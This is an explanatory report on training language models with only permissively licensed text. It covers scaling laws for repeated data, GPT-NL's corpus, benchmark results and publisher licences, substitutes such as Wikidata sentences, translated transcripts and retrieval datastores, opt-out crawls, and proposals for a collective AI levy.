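Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to estimate how much repeated passes over the same text help (*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023). Up to four passes, repeated text was almost as good as new text, as measured by loss (the logarithm of perplexity; lower is better). An 8.7-billion-parameter model that saw 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens.

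Their formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, because the model has already learned some of what the text can teach it. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate as:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

- D′ is the effective amount of data, meaning the number of new tokens that would be equally useful.
- U is the number of unique tokens.
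- R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so ten passes means R = 9.
- R\* is a constant that controls how quickly repeats lose their value.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R\* as 15.387756. With this value, each pass is worth about 94% of the previous one. However many passes a developer makes, D′ never exceeds U × (1 + R\*), or about 16.4 times the unique text.

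GPT-NL's public corpus has about 36 billion Dutch tokens, according to van Oort and colleagues. Suppose a developer uses them ten times, for a total of 360 billion:

D′ = 36 + 36 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−9/15.39)) ≈ 281 billion

The ten passes are equivalent to 281 billion new tokens, or 78% of the value of the same amount of new text. More repetition could raise that to at most about 590 billion, so repeating this corpus could not give a developer the equivalent of a trillion Dutch tokens, even with unlimited computing power.

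The same formula gives a rough estimate of the loss in the second Comma run. Twelve passes over a source are worth about as much as 8.9 passes' worth of new data, so roughly a quarter of the training on the most repeated sources was wasted.

### Newer versions of the formula

The constant is given to six decimal places, but it is much less precisely known. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to their own models and got 7.75. They got 13.97 with strong weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's parameters small and reduces memorisation. Refitting the formula to the 2023 runs gave 23.82. The table repeats the Dutch example with each constant.

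| Basis for R\* | R\* | Value of ten passes (billion tokens) | Ceiling (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 15.39 | 281 | 590 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard training | 7.75 | 228 | 315 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 13.97 | 275 | 539 |
| The 2023 runs, refitted | 23.82 | 306 | 894 |

Lovelace and colleagues also object to the form of the equation. In the 2023 version, an extra pass can be useless but never harmful, and Muennighoff and colleagues had left out some runs in which the loss went up. In practice, a model may start to memorise its training text and get worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. Large models do this sooner than small ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens as fully useful but add a separate penalty. In the simplest version, the penalty is:

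P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, and P is a constant of about 0.023 in standard training. For a 26-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-NL, nine repeats of 36 billion tokens would add 0.023 × 9 × 26/36, or about 0.15, to the loss. With their other constants, the additional training would lower the loss by only about 0.10, so ten passes would leave the model worse than one pass would. Strong weight decay cuts the penalty by about 70%, which would make ten passes roughly as good as one.

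These last figures are an extrapolation, since Lovelace and colleagues tested the formula on models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes. Their more complex version of the formula gives a much larger penalty at this size. Like Muennighoff and colleagues, they repeated the whole corpus, while a Dutch developer would probably mix the repeated Dutch with English and code.

The two groups also disagreed on how to use extra computing power. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more passes, while Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to baseline constants that the 2023 team had taken from another group's experiments. When the constants are fitted to the 2023 runs instead, the older formula also leads to larger models. In a test with 500 million unique tokens and equal computation,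 a 2.2-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 17.7 after three passes, compared with 19.3 for a 950-million-parameter model after seven. The larger model costs more to run after training, which matters to a developer who plans to serve many users.

Other recent work adds reasons not to treat any one constant as final. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that a larger corpus tolerates more passes, which would favour the Common Pile over the Dutch corpus. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) includes the price of text in the calculation and finds that as text becomes more expensive, the best plan shifts towards a smaller corpus and more passes. This is useful for developers who pay for licences. The type of model may matter too. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) concludes that diffusion models, which refine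 a whole passage in steps, do better than ordinary language models when text is scarce.

### The GPT-NL model

*System Architecture Document Training Pipeline* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-billion-parameter model that the GPT-NL developers trained with heavy repetition on almost 2 trillion tokens between June and December 2025. The developers added newspapers under a paid agreement with Dutch publishers, so the model is not a pure test of permissive data.

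With these additions, they had about 61 billion unique Dutch tokens. The model was trained on 373 billion Dutch tokens in the three main rounds and, according to one of two conflicting tables, another 73 billion in the closing phase, for an average of about seven passes over the data. Under the 2023 formula, those 446 billion tokens were as useful as 377 billion new ones, or 325 billion with the lower constant of 7.75. Repetition therefore wasted roughly 16% to 27% of the Dutch training, which seems acceptable in exchange for having more Dutch in the mixture.

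Even so, the test results are weak. The table gives approximate EuroEval scores for the base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions. EuroEval is a collection of tests for European languages.

| Skill | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 58% | 90% |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 38% | 36% |
| Recognising ungrammatical sentences | 17% | 19% |
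| Answering questions about a passage | 66% | 51% |
| General knowledge | 10% | 2% |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 3% | −2% |
| Summarising | 67% | 61% |

Scores can fall below zero, so guessing on the multiple-choice tests probably gives about 0% rather than 25%. The model was therefore close to guessing on Dutch knowledge and common sense. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues also tested it on machine-translated versions of HellaSwag and MMLU during training, with the same result. By comparison, *EuroLLM-9B* (2025) reports Dutch scores of 63% on HellaSwag and 59% on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B, and 68% and 57% for its own 9-billion-parameter model. Differences in test set-up are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

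Some of the low scores may reflect the tests more than the model's knowledge. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues point out that the model has trouble answering with a single letter, as some of the tests require. It also scored about 80% in English on PIQA, which tests knowledge of everyday objects, so it should do better than chance on HellaSwag.

The licence filter cannot fully explain GPT-NL's lower MMLU score, because Comma v0.1-2T scored 49.8% with a similar number of tokens and about a quarter as many parameters. The choice of English text is another plausible cause. About 76% of GPT-NL's English tokens came from sources its developers rated low or medium quality. These sources appear to be largely old books and newspapers. The developers repeated them as often as the better sources in the main training rounds, whereas Kandpal and colleagues used most of their old books sparingly.

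GPT-NL's developers mainly want it to summarise and simplify documents that a user supplies and to answer questions about them, so general knowledge matters less to them. But an intermediate version was also weak at finding and combining information in long texts. It averaged 80% on inputs of about 4,000 tokens and 70% at 16,000, while Llama 3.1 scored 95% and 92%. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues describe its performance as very inferior even to that of smaller models from a couple of years earlier.

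GPT-NL's results were better on its developers' own instruction-following tests, which another AI model graded. After both models were trained on the same instructions, OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on about six times as many tokens, did only slightly better than GPT-NL. However, the test questions came from the same sources as the instructions, and GPT-NL again did poorly on EuroEval.

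The public claims from 2026 are modest. According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026), the project's February progress report says that the model summarises better than older models such as GPT-3, from 2020. Five organisations began testing a beta version that month. One pilot compares it with the models now behind Gem, a virtual assistant for Dutch municipalities, and another compares it with a commercial model that helps civil servants write plainer letters. TNO's *GPT-NL* lists a newsroom trial with the publisher DPG Media in November. CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* (2026) says the public version is expected at the end of the year. The pilots and the newsroom trial should show better than HellaSwag whether the model is useful to a ministry or a newspaper.

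### The distance from the leading models

Comma v0.1-2T is probably the strongest general-purpose model trained only on openly licensed text, and it roughly matches models of its size from 2023 and early 2024 that were trained on unlicensed text. Most of the alternatives are smaller. Pleias, the French company behind Common Corpus, has trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on it, and the largest MixtureVitae model has 1.7 billion. Others have a different purpose. *Under the Influence* (2026), for instance, uses models trained on part of Common Corpus to study methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

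Qwen3 8B beat both Comma models on all 11 tests. It is a small model from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the Comma models trail the leading models by much more than the table shows. Tests like HellaSwag are now too easy to measure that gap.

Comma v0.1-2T scores an average of 13.9 points below Qwen3 8B. DeepSeek LLM, the best model trained with the same compute budget but no licence filter, is older than Qwen3 and trails it by 12.5 points, about 90% as much. Much of this gap comes from compute, since Qwen3 8B used about 20 times as much as Comma. Developers had also learned to select and prepare text better by the time Qwen3 was trained, but the scores do not measure how much that contributed.

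The average does not show how sharply Comma's relative performance varies between benchmarks. On MMLU, Comma is 27 points behind Qwen3 but slightly ahead of DeepSeek LLM and Llama 2, so the licence filter does not seem to have lowered its score. On HellaSwag, Llama 2 almost matches Qwen3 with an eighteenth of the training tokens, while Comma is almost 12 points behind Llama 2. Nearly all of Comma's gap to Qwen3 on HellaSwag therefore comes from the text rather than the number of training tokens.

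A larger training budget would also be harder to use well with only licensed text. The cleaned Common Pile contains roughly 460 billion tokens. By the 2023 formula, no number of passes could make it worth more than about 7.5 trillion new tokens, or 4 trillion with the lower constant. Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion. A developer could add Common Corpus, which has 2 trillion tokens, but less than half of it is in English and much of it is old. More money would therefore close only part of the gap, because using Qwen3's budget well would take far more licensed text than the Common Pile contains.

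## How developers fill the gaps

Developers can replace some of the text that a permissive-only rule excludes by buying licences, turning databases into sentences, translating foreign text, or letting the model retrieve documents it wasn't trained on. The GPT-NL developers use all four methods, and the first three supplied more than half of their unique Dutch text.

| Source of GPT-NL's Dutch text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
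|---|---|---|
| Text licensed from publishers and other owners | 25 | 41% |
| Machine-translated video transcripts | 6.2 | 10% |
| Sentences made from Wikidata | 1.3 | 2% |
| All other text, mostly official documents | 28.9 | 47% |

### Licences from news publishers

In July 2025, TNO announced an agreement with NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of Dutch commercial news publishers. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), the publishers and the news agency ANP supplied over 20 billion tokens, including articles from more than 30 national and regional titles. A presentation by GPT-NL (2026) describes the archive as 25 years of news. Recent journalism is one of the largest gaps in permissive corpora, and newspapers provided most of the benefit in the Norwegian experiment with copyrighted text.

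Smaller contributors supplied the rest. GPT-NL's published list includes the Dutch central bank, a medical journal, several colleges and the travel-blog site Waarbenjij, a rare source of everyday writing. It also includes the Dutch Language Institute, whose collection dates mainly from 1950 to 2000, the period for which public-domain and openly licensed text is scarcest.

Buying a licence can still leave questions about where text came from. The description of the institute's collection lists Wikipedia as a source for one corpus, the commercial version of Lassy Large. Some share-alike text may therefore have entered GPT-NL's training data through a paid agreement, although the developers excluded Wikipedia itself.

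The project could not afford to pay for licences in advance. GPT-NL (2025) estimated in a presentation that this would have cost millions of euros, and the whole project had a budget of €13.5 million. Instead, contributors share half of the revenue from commercial licences for the model, received either as money or as access to the model. The other half pays for further development.

Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), an analysis by a European digital policy group, points out that this share is worth very little if few customers buy the model. It also cites the Dutch authors' union, which says it is unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will receive anything. Publishers may have accepted these terms partly because GPT-NL is a non-profit project run by public bodies. A company wanting the same archives would probably have to pay more upfront.

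### Extraction and withdrawal

The publishers worried about what would happen to their articles inside a model. TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) says the developers therefore added technical measures to stop users from extracting licensed text, but it does not describe the measures or give test results. These measures matter more than usual for this model because the developers trained it on their Dutch text about seven times on average, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

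The developers originally planned to let contributors leave at any time, but dropped this because they cannot retrain the model for every request or make sure that every customer switches to the new version. TNO now describes two options for a publisher that withdraws. The developers can try to keep its content out of the model's answers, or the publisher can keep being paid until a new version replaces the current model. Under either option, the current model keeps whatever it learned from the articles.

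These promises also limit how freely the developers can share the model. TNO releases the weights only under a controlled licence, so it knows who uses them and can tell those users about changes, for instance after a contributor withdraws. It couldn't do this with an ordinary open release, because anybody could pass on a copy.

The project keeps the licensed text private but publishes descriptions of each collection, including its dates and estimated quality. Other developers cannot train on the articles or check them for duplicates and errors, and another Dutch developer would have to negotiate a separate agreement. Buying text therefore helps one model much more than it adds to the supply of open Dutch data.

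### Text that nobody can license in bulk

A developer can buy a licence only from somebody who owns the rights. SURF, one of the organisations behind GPT-NL, asked Dutch universities for material from their online archives. In its advice on the request, UKB (2025), the consortium of Dutch university libraries, concluded that the universities could not give permission for most of it:

- Students own the copyright in their bachelor's and master's theses.
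- PhD candidates usually own the copyright in their dissertations, unless they have transferred it to a publisher.
- Publishers hold the rights to paywalled articles that Dutch law lets universities post after six months, and other people may only read those copies.

To use the existing theses, the developers or the universities would have to contact each former student. Universities could make future theses available by changing the licence that students sign and letting them refuse. The library directors did not object to the use of CC0 and CC BY articles, though they could not formally approve it either.

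News archives also contain a lot of personal information, which a copyright licence does not cover. *Journalism as Data*, an article about licensing such archives to AI companies, advises publishers to examine their position under EU data protection law carefully. The GPT-NL developers use software to remove personal data before training. Van Oort and colleagues checked 100 documents from the public corpus by hand. They found no personal data that the software had missed, but it had wrongly replaced some other information. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out missed personal data elsewhere in a corpus of this size.

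### Wikidata sentences in place of Wikipedia

Van Oort and colleagues used Wikidata to recover some of the knowledge they lost with Wikipedia. Wikidata is a database of facts under CC0, so it has no share-alike condition. It stores each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The developers turned these into 1.3 billion tokens of Dutch text in three steps:

1. A script converted the triples into sentences with fixed patterns. The results were often repetitive or unnatural.
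2. Phi-4, a Microsoft language model under the MIT licence, reworded the sentences.
3. Filters removed trivial facts and, to protect privacy, entries about people who have no Wikipedia page.

In the published example of the first step, the script turns the triple "Willem-Alexander – noble title – Prince of Orange" into the Dutch sentence "Willem-Alexander heeft de titel Prins van Oranje" ("Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange").

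The sentence is grammatical but out of date. Willem-Alexander held the title as heir to the Dutch throne, and it passed to his eldest daughter when he became king in 2013. Wikidata can store start and end dates with a fact, but this example uses only the three basic parts. A model trained on the sentence would learn that he still holds the title.

An encyclopedia article would explain that the title belongs to the heir, that it comes from a former principality in southern France, and that it changed hands because Queen Beatrix abdicated. Other triples could supply some of these facts, but not how they are connected. The loss is greater for subjects that involve a process or an argument. Triples can record that photosynthesis is a biological process that produces oxygen, while an article can explain step by step how a plant uses light to make sugar.

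A model also learns from how an article is written, including how the writer defines a term, returns to it several paragraphs later, and weighs two historians' accounts of the same war. A list of reworded facts contains much less of this, and van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that Phi-4's versions are still worse than human writing.

GPT-NL's developers did not train a model without the Wikidata text, so its benefit is unknown. GPT-NL's poor scores on Dutch general knowledge suggest that this text did not make up for the missing encyclopedia, though it was only 2% of the unique Dutch text.

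### Translated speech

Van Oort and colleagues translated video transcripts to add text by a wide variety of people. They took the English and Spanish transcripts in YouTube Commons, the two largest groups, and left out videos that already had a Dutch version. They removed duplicates and most markers such as "[laughter]", then translated the rest into Dutch with MADLAD-400, an open translation model under the Apache 2.0 licence. This produced 6.2 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as Wikidata did.

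The transcripts add subjects that council papers rarely cover, in language closer to conversation. But they are a poor substitute for recordings of Dutch speakers. A translated American video about car repairs contains little about Dutch garages, and the translation usually lacks the dialect words and expressions that a Dutch mechanic would use.

Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next. If speech recognition software transcribes "thyme" as "time" in a recipe, the Dutch version may contain "tijd" instead of "tijm". Van Oort and colleagues do not give an error rate for the translations. The licence problems with YouTube Commons also remain.

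### The dispute over rewritten and generated text

Phi-4 and MADLAD-400 were trained on text that the GPT-NL developers would not have accepted, including ordinary web pages. The Common Pile's developers avoid generated text for this reason. Van Oort and colleagues accept generated text when a model transforms a permissible source, but not when the model supplies the content itself.

Limiting the model to rewording sources makes facts traceable. A developer can compare Phi-4's rewording of a Wikidata entry about Rembrandt with the entry itself. If Phi-4 writes the article from its own knowledge, nobody can reliably tell where the facts or the wording came from. The limit also reduces invented facts, though a model may still add or change something while rewording.

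The legal risk in a reworded sentence is probably small, because copyright protects particular wording, not a general ability to write Dutch. One short sentence about a royal title leaves a model little room to reproduce a memorised passage from a novel. The risk grows when a model writes longer texts under looser instructions. A developer could reduce it by searching the output for long matches with known works, though this would miss close paraphrases.

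TNO trains GPT-NL from scratch partly to avoid inheriting copyright risks from existing models, but using Phi-4 brings back a little of that risk.

There is a larger inconsistency in why Van Oort and colleagues exclude Wikipedia, which is that a model might legally be an adaptation of its training text. If it is, Phi-4 may be an adaptation of the web pages it was trained on, and Microsoft might have needed permission from their owners to release it under the MIT licence. A sentence reworded by Phi-4 would not necessarily be an adaptation of any of those pages, but Phi-4's licence would offer little assurance. Developers who reject the idea that models are adaptations have less reason to worry about Phi-4 and less reason to exclude Wikipedia.

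Excluding all generated text can weaken a model. Most of MixtureVitae's skill at word problems came from mathematics, reasoning and instruction data, much of it generated by language models. A developer could avoid most of the doubt by rewriting with a model trained only on openly licensed text. Comma could do this in English, although it is much weaker than Phi-4. In Dutch, the closest candidate is GPT-NL itself.

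### SILO's datastore

A model can also use text it was not trained on. Min and colleagues designed SILO to do this, building it around models they trained on the Open License Corpus. In their main experiments, they trained the model only on public-domain text and permissively licensed software. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, in a separate datastore that the system searches while it runs.

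They tested two ways of using the datastore. One finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, as many chatbots do when they search the web. The other, called kNN-LM, changes the model's predictions directly:

1. Before anyone uses the system, the model processes all the text in the datastore. For each position, software saves the token that comes next, together with a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents the preceding text.
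2. When the model is about to predict a token, software finds the saved vectors most similar to the vector for the current text.
3. The tokens that followed those passages receive probabilities, and closer matches count for more.
4. The system combines these probabilities with the model's own.

The last step is a weighted average:

p(token) = λ × p_datastore(token) + (1 − λ) × p_model(token)

Here λ, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the datastore. Suppose the text so far is "The minister resigned on", and the model gives the correct next word, "Tuesday", a probability of 0.1. The datastore contains several news reports about the resignation and gives "Tuesday" 0.8. If λ is 0.3, the combined probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, about three times what the unchanged model gives by itself.

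Both methods improved predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text, but kNN-LM worked better. On average across the test domains, it closed 90% of the perplexity gap with Pythia, the comparison model trained on the Pile. Closing 90% of the gap between the two models' average perplexities would lower the licensed model's from 17.3 to about 12, compared with 11.4 for Pythia.

That is a very large improvement for a model that had trained on hardly any news. But a datastore may help less with tasks that need reasoning about several documents at once, and it has to contain text similar to what the user is writing about. Min and colleagues found that larger datastores gave better results, but they also need more storage. If each vector has 2,048 numbers and each number takes two bytes, a datastore of one billion tokens needs about 4 terabytes for the uncompressed vectors alone.

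### Legal risk in a datastore

Withdrawing text from a datastore is much easier than withdrawing it from GPT-NL. If a publisher objects, the developer can delete its articles and the system immediately stops using them. The system can also identify which stored texts influenced a sentence and credit their authors. Min and colleagues argue that these features could strengthen a fair use defence, but do not claim to have removed the legal risk.

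The risk may even increase in some respects. A datastore that holds a book's text plainly contains a copy of the book, while lawyers can argue about whether a model's parameters do. The EU's text and data mining exception lets developers keep copies only as long as they need them for mining, and a permanent store used to answer customers' questions may go beyond that. The system's answers could also reproduce a news article closely enough to infringe its copyright.

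A datastore is much safer for text with an open licence, and it could solve most of the problem with Wikipedia. A company could store the articles unchanged, link to them in its answers, and keep them out of training. Share-alike would then apply to an answer that adapted an article's wording, but there would be little basis for applying it to the model. The model could use Wikipedia's facts, but it would not learn to write or reason from the articles as it might in training.

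### Documents supplied by users

The GPT-NL developers expect customers to supply much of the current information. In TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), van Oort describes a system in which an organisation's data stays in-house as far as possible while the model works with its documents. The Dutch interior ministry is piloting GPT-NL in a digital assistant that answers questions from the government website Overheid.nl. TNO plans to compare the answers with those of the commercial model the assistant now uses.

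Putting a ministry's own documents in the model's input avoids many copyright problems, because the ministry normally has the right to use them. This approach also suits a model with little recent knowledge, since the input can include a web page about this year's housing benefit.

However, the model still needs general knowledge to interpret the text it is given. A letter about housing benefit may not explain what a landlord or a tax return is, and a model with weak general knowledge may misinterpret it. GPT-NL's difficulty with long texts adds to the problem. The developers are working on this, and Computer Weekly reports that their short-term plans include better retrieval.

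### Web crawls that respect opt-outs

A European developer can recover far more text by relying on the text and data mining exception instead of licences. Apertus, a model released by a Swiss public consortium in September 2025, takes this approach. Its developers train on the open web but remove pages whose owners have opted out, even from crawls made before the opt-out.

Open Future compared the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus with GPT-NL on four Dutch tests, using versions of both models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Apertus did better on all four, though it is less than a third of GPT-NL's size and was not designed specifically for Dutch. On general knowledge, where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect score is 100, Apertus scored about 41 and GPT-NL scored barely above guessing. GPT-NL also scored near the practical minimum on summarising, which is one of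 its main purposes.

Open Future acknowledges that this is not a controlled experiment, because Apertus has a larger corpus with a different mix of text. Open Future still concludes that GPT-NL's refusal to use lawful data limits the model's performance. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to the refusal. GPT-NL's large share of old English books may also contribute.

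More Dutch text would reduce the need for repetition. Open Future cites a figure of more than 150 billion Dutch tokens for HPLT v3.0, a web collection. Adding 150 billion to GPT-NL's 61 billion would have cut the average number of passes over the Dutch text from about seven to about two. The actual benefit would be smaller, since some of the pages would be duplicates or have opt-outs.

A developer that uses an opt-out crawl again faces doubts about whether the exception covers training and whether software can find every opt-out, and still could not publish the pages. The absence of an opt-out is also weak evidence that an author agrees. UKB knows of no Dutch student who has opted out of commercial text mining. It says this is because most students have never heard of the option and no university has set up a way to use it. Many of their theses are freely available online, so a developer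 that relied on the exception might be able to use them lawfully. UKB still considers it unethical, and contrary to the universities' duty of care, to approve such use retroactively.

### Proposals for collective payment

Some policy groups and developers want to replace the opt-out with a mandatory payment from every commercial AI provider. The French AI company Mistral called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. In November, Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) set out a more detailed plan in response to a European Commission consultation. It argues that individual licences are mostly between the largest AI companies and the largest publishers, and leave out small developers and most individual authors.

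Under the plan, a company that sold access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single fund, wherever it had trained the model. In return, owners of publicly available content could no longer opt out of training. They could still put their work behind a paywall and sell licences to it. The plan would not change the rules for systems that retrieve documents to answer questions.

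Most of the money would go to creators and other rights holders through the organisations that already collect royalties for them, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. These institutions supply much of the text in permissive corpora, but they often have no copyright to license. Research and open-source releases would be exempt until somebody sold access to the model.

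Open Future sees GPT-NL's agreement as a small, voluntary version of such a levy, because it also pools revenue and divides it among contributors. The main difference is that only GPT-NL pays under its agreement, while all AI providers would pay the levy. If GPT-NL earned €2 million a year and all AI providers together earned €10 billion from model access in the EU, GPT-NL's contributors would share €1 million, while a 1% levy would raise €100 million. These amounts are illustrative, and Open Future has left the rate and the size of each share open for discussion.

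Rights holders have so far opposed such levies because they would lose the right to refuse. The plan would not satisfy authors who object to AI training at any price, or those whose share of the fund came to a few euros a year. Supporters can answer that opting out earns authors nothing unless a developer then offers to buy a licence, and developers rarely make such offers to individuals.

The levy could also weaken the commercial case for permissive-only training. Public-domain books and CC BY papers are publicly available content too, so a company that trained only on them might have to pay the same percentage as one that used the whole web, and get much less text for it. Developers who want to publish their corpus would still need open licences, and so might those who sell models outside the EU, where the levy would not protect them.
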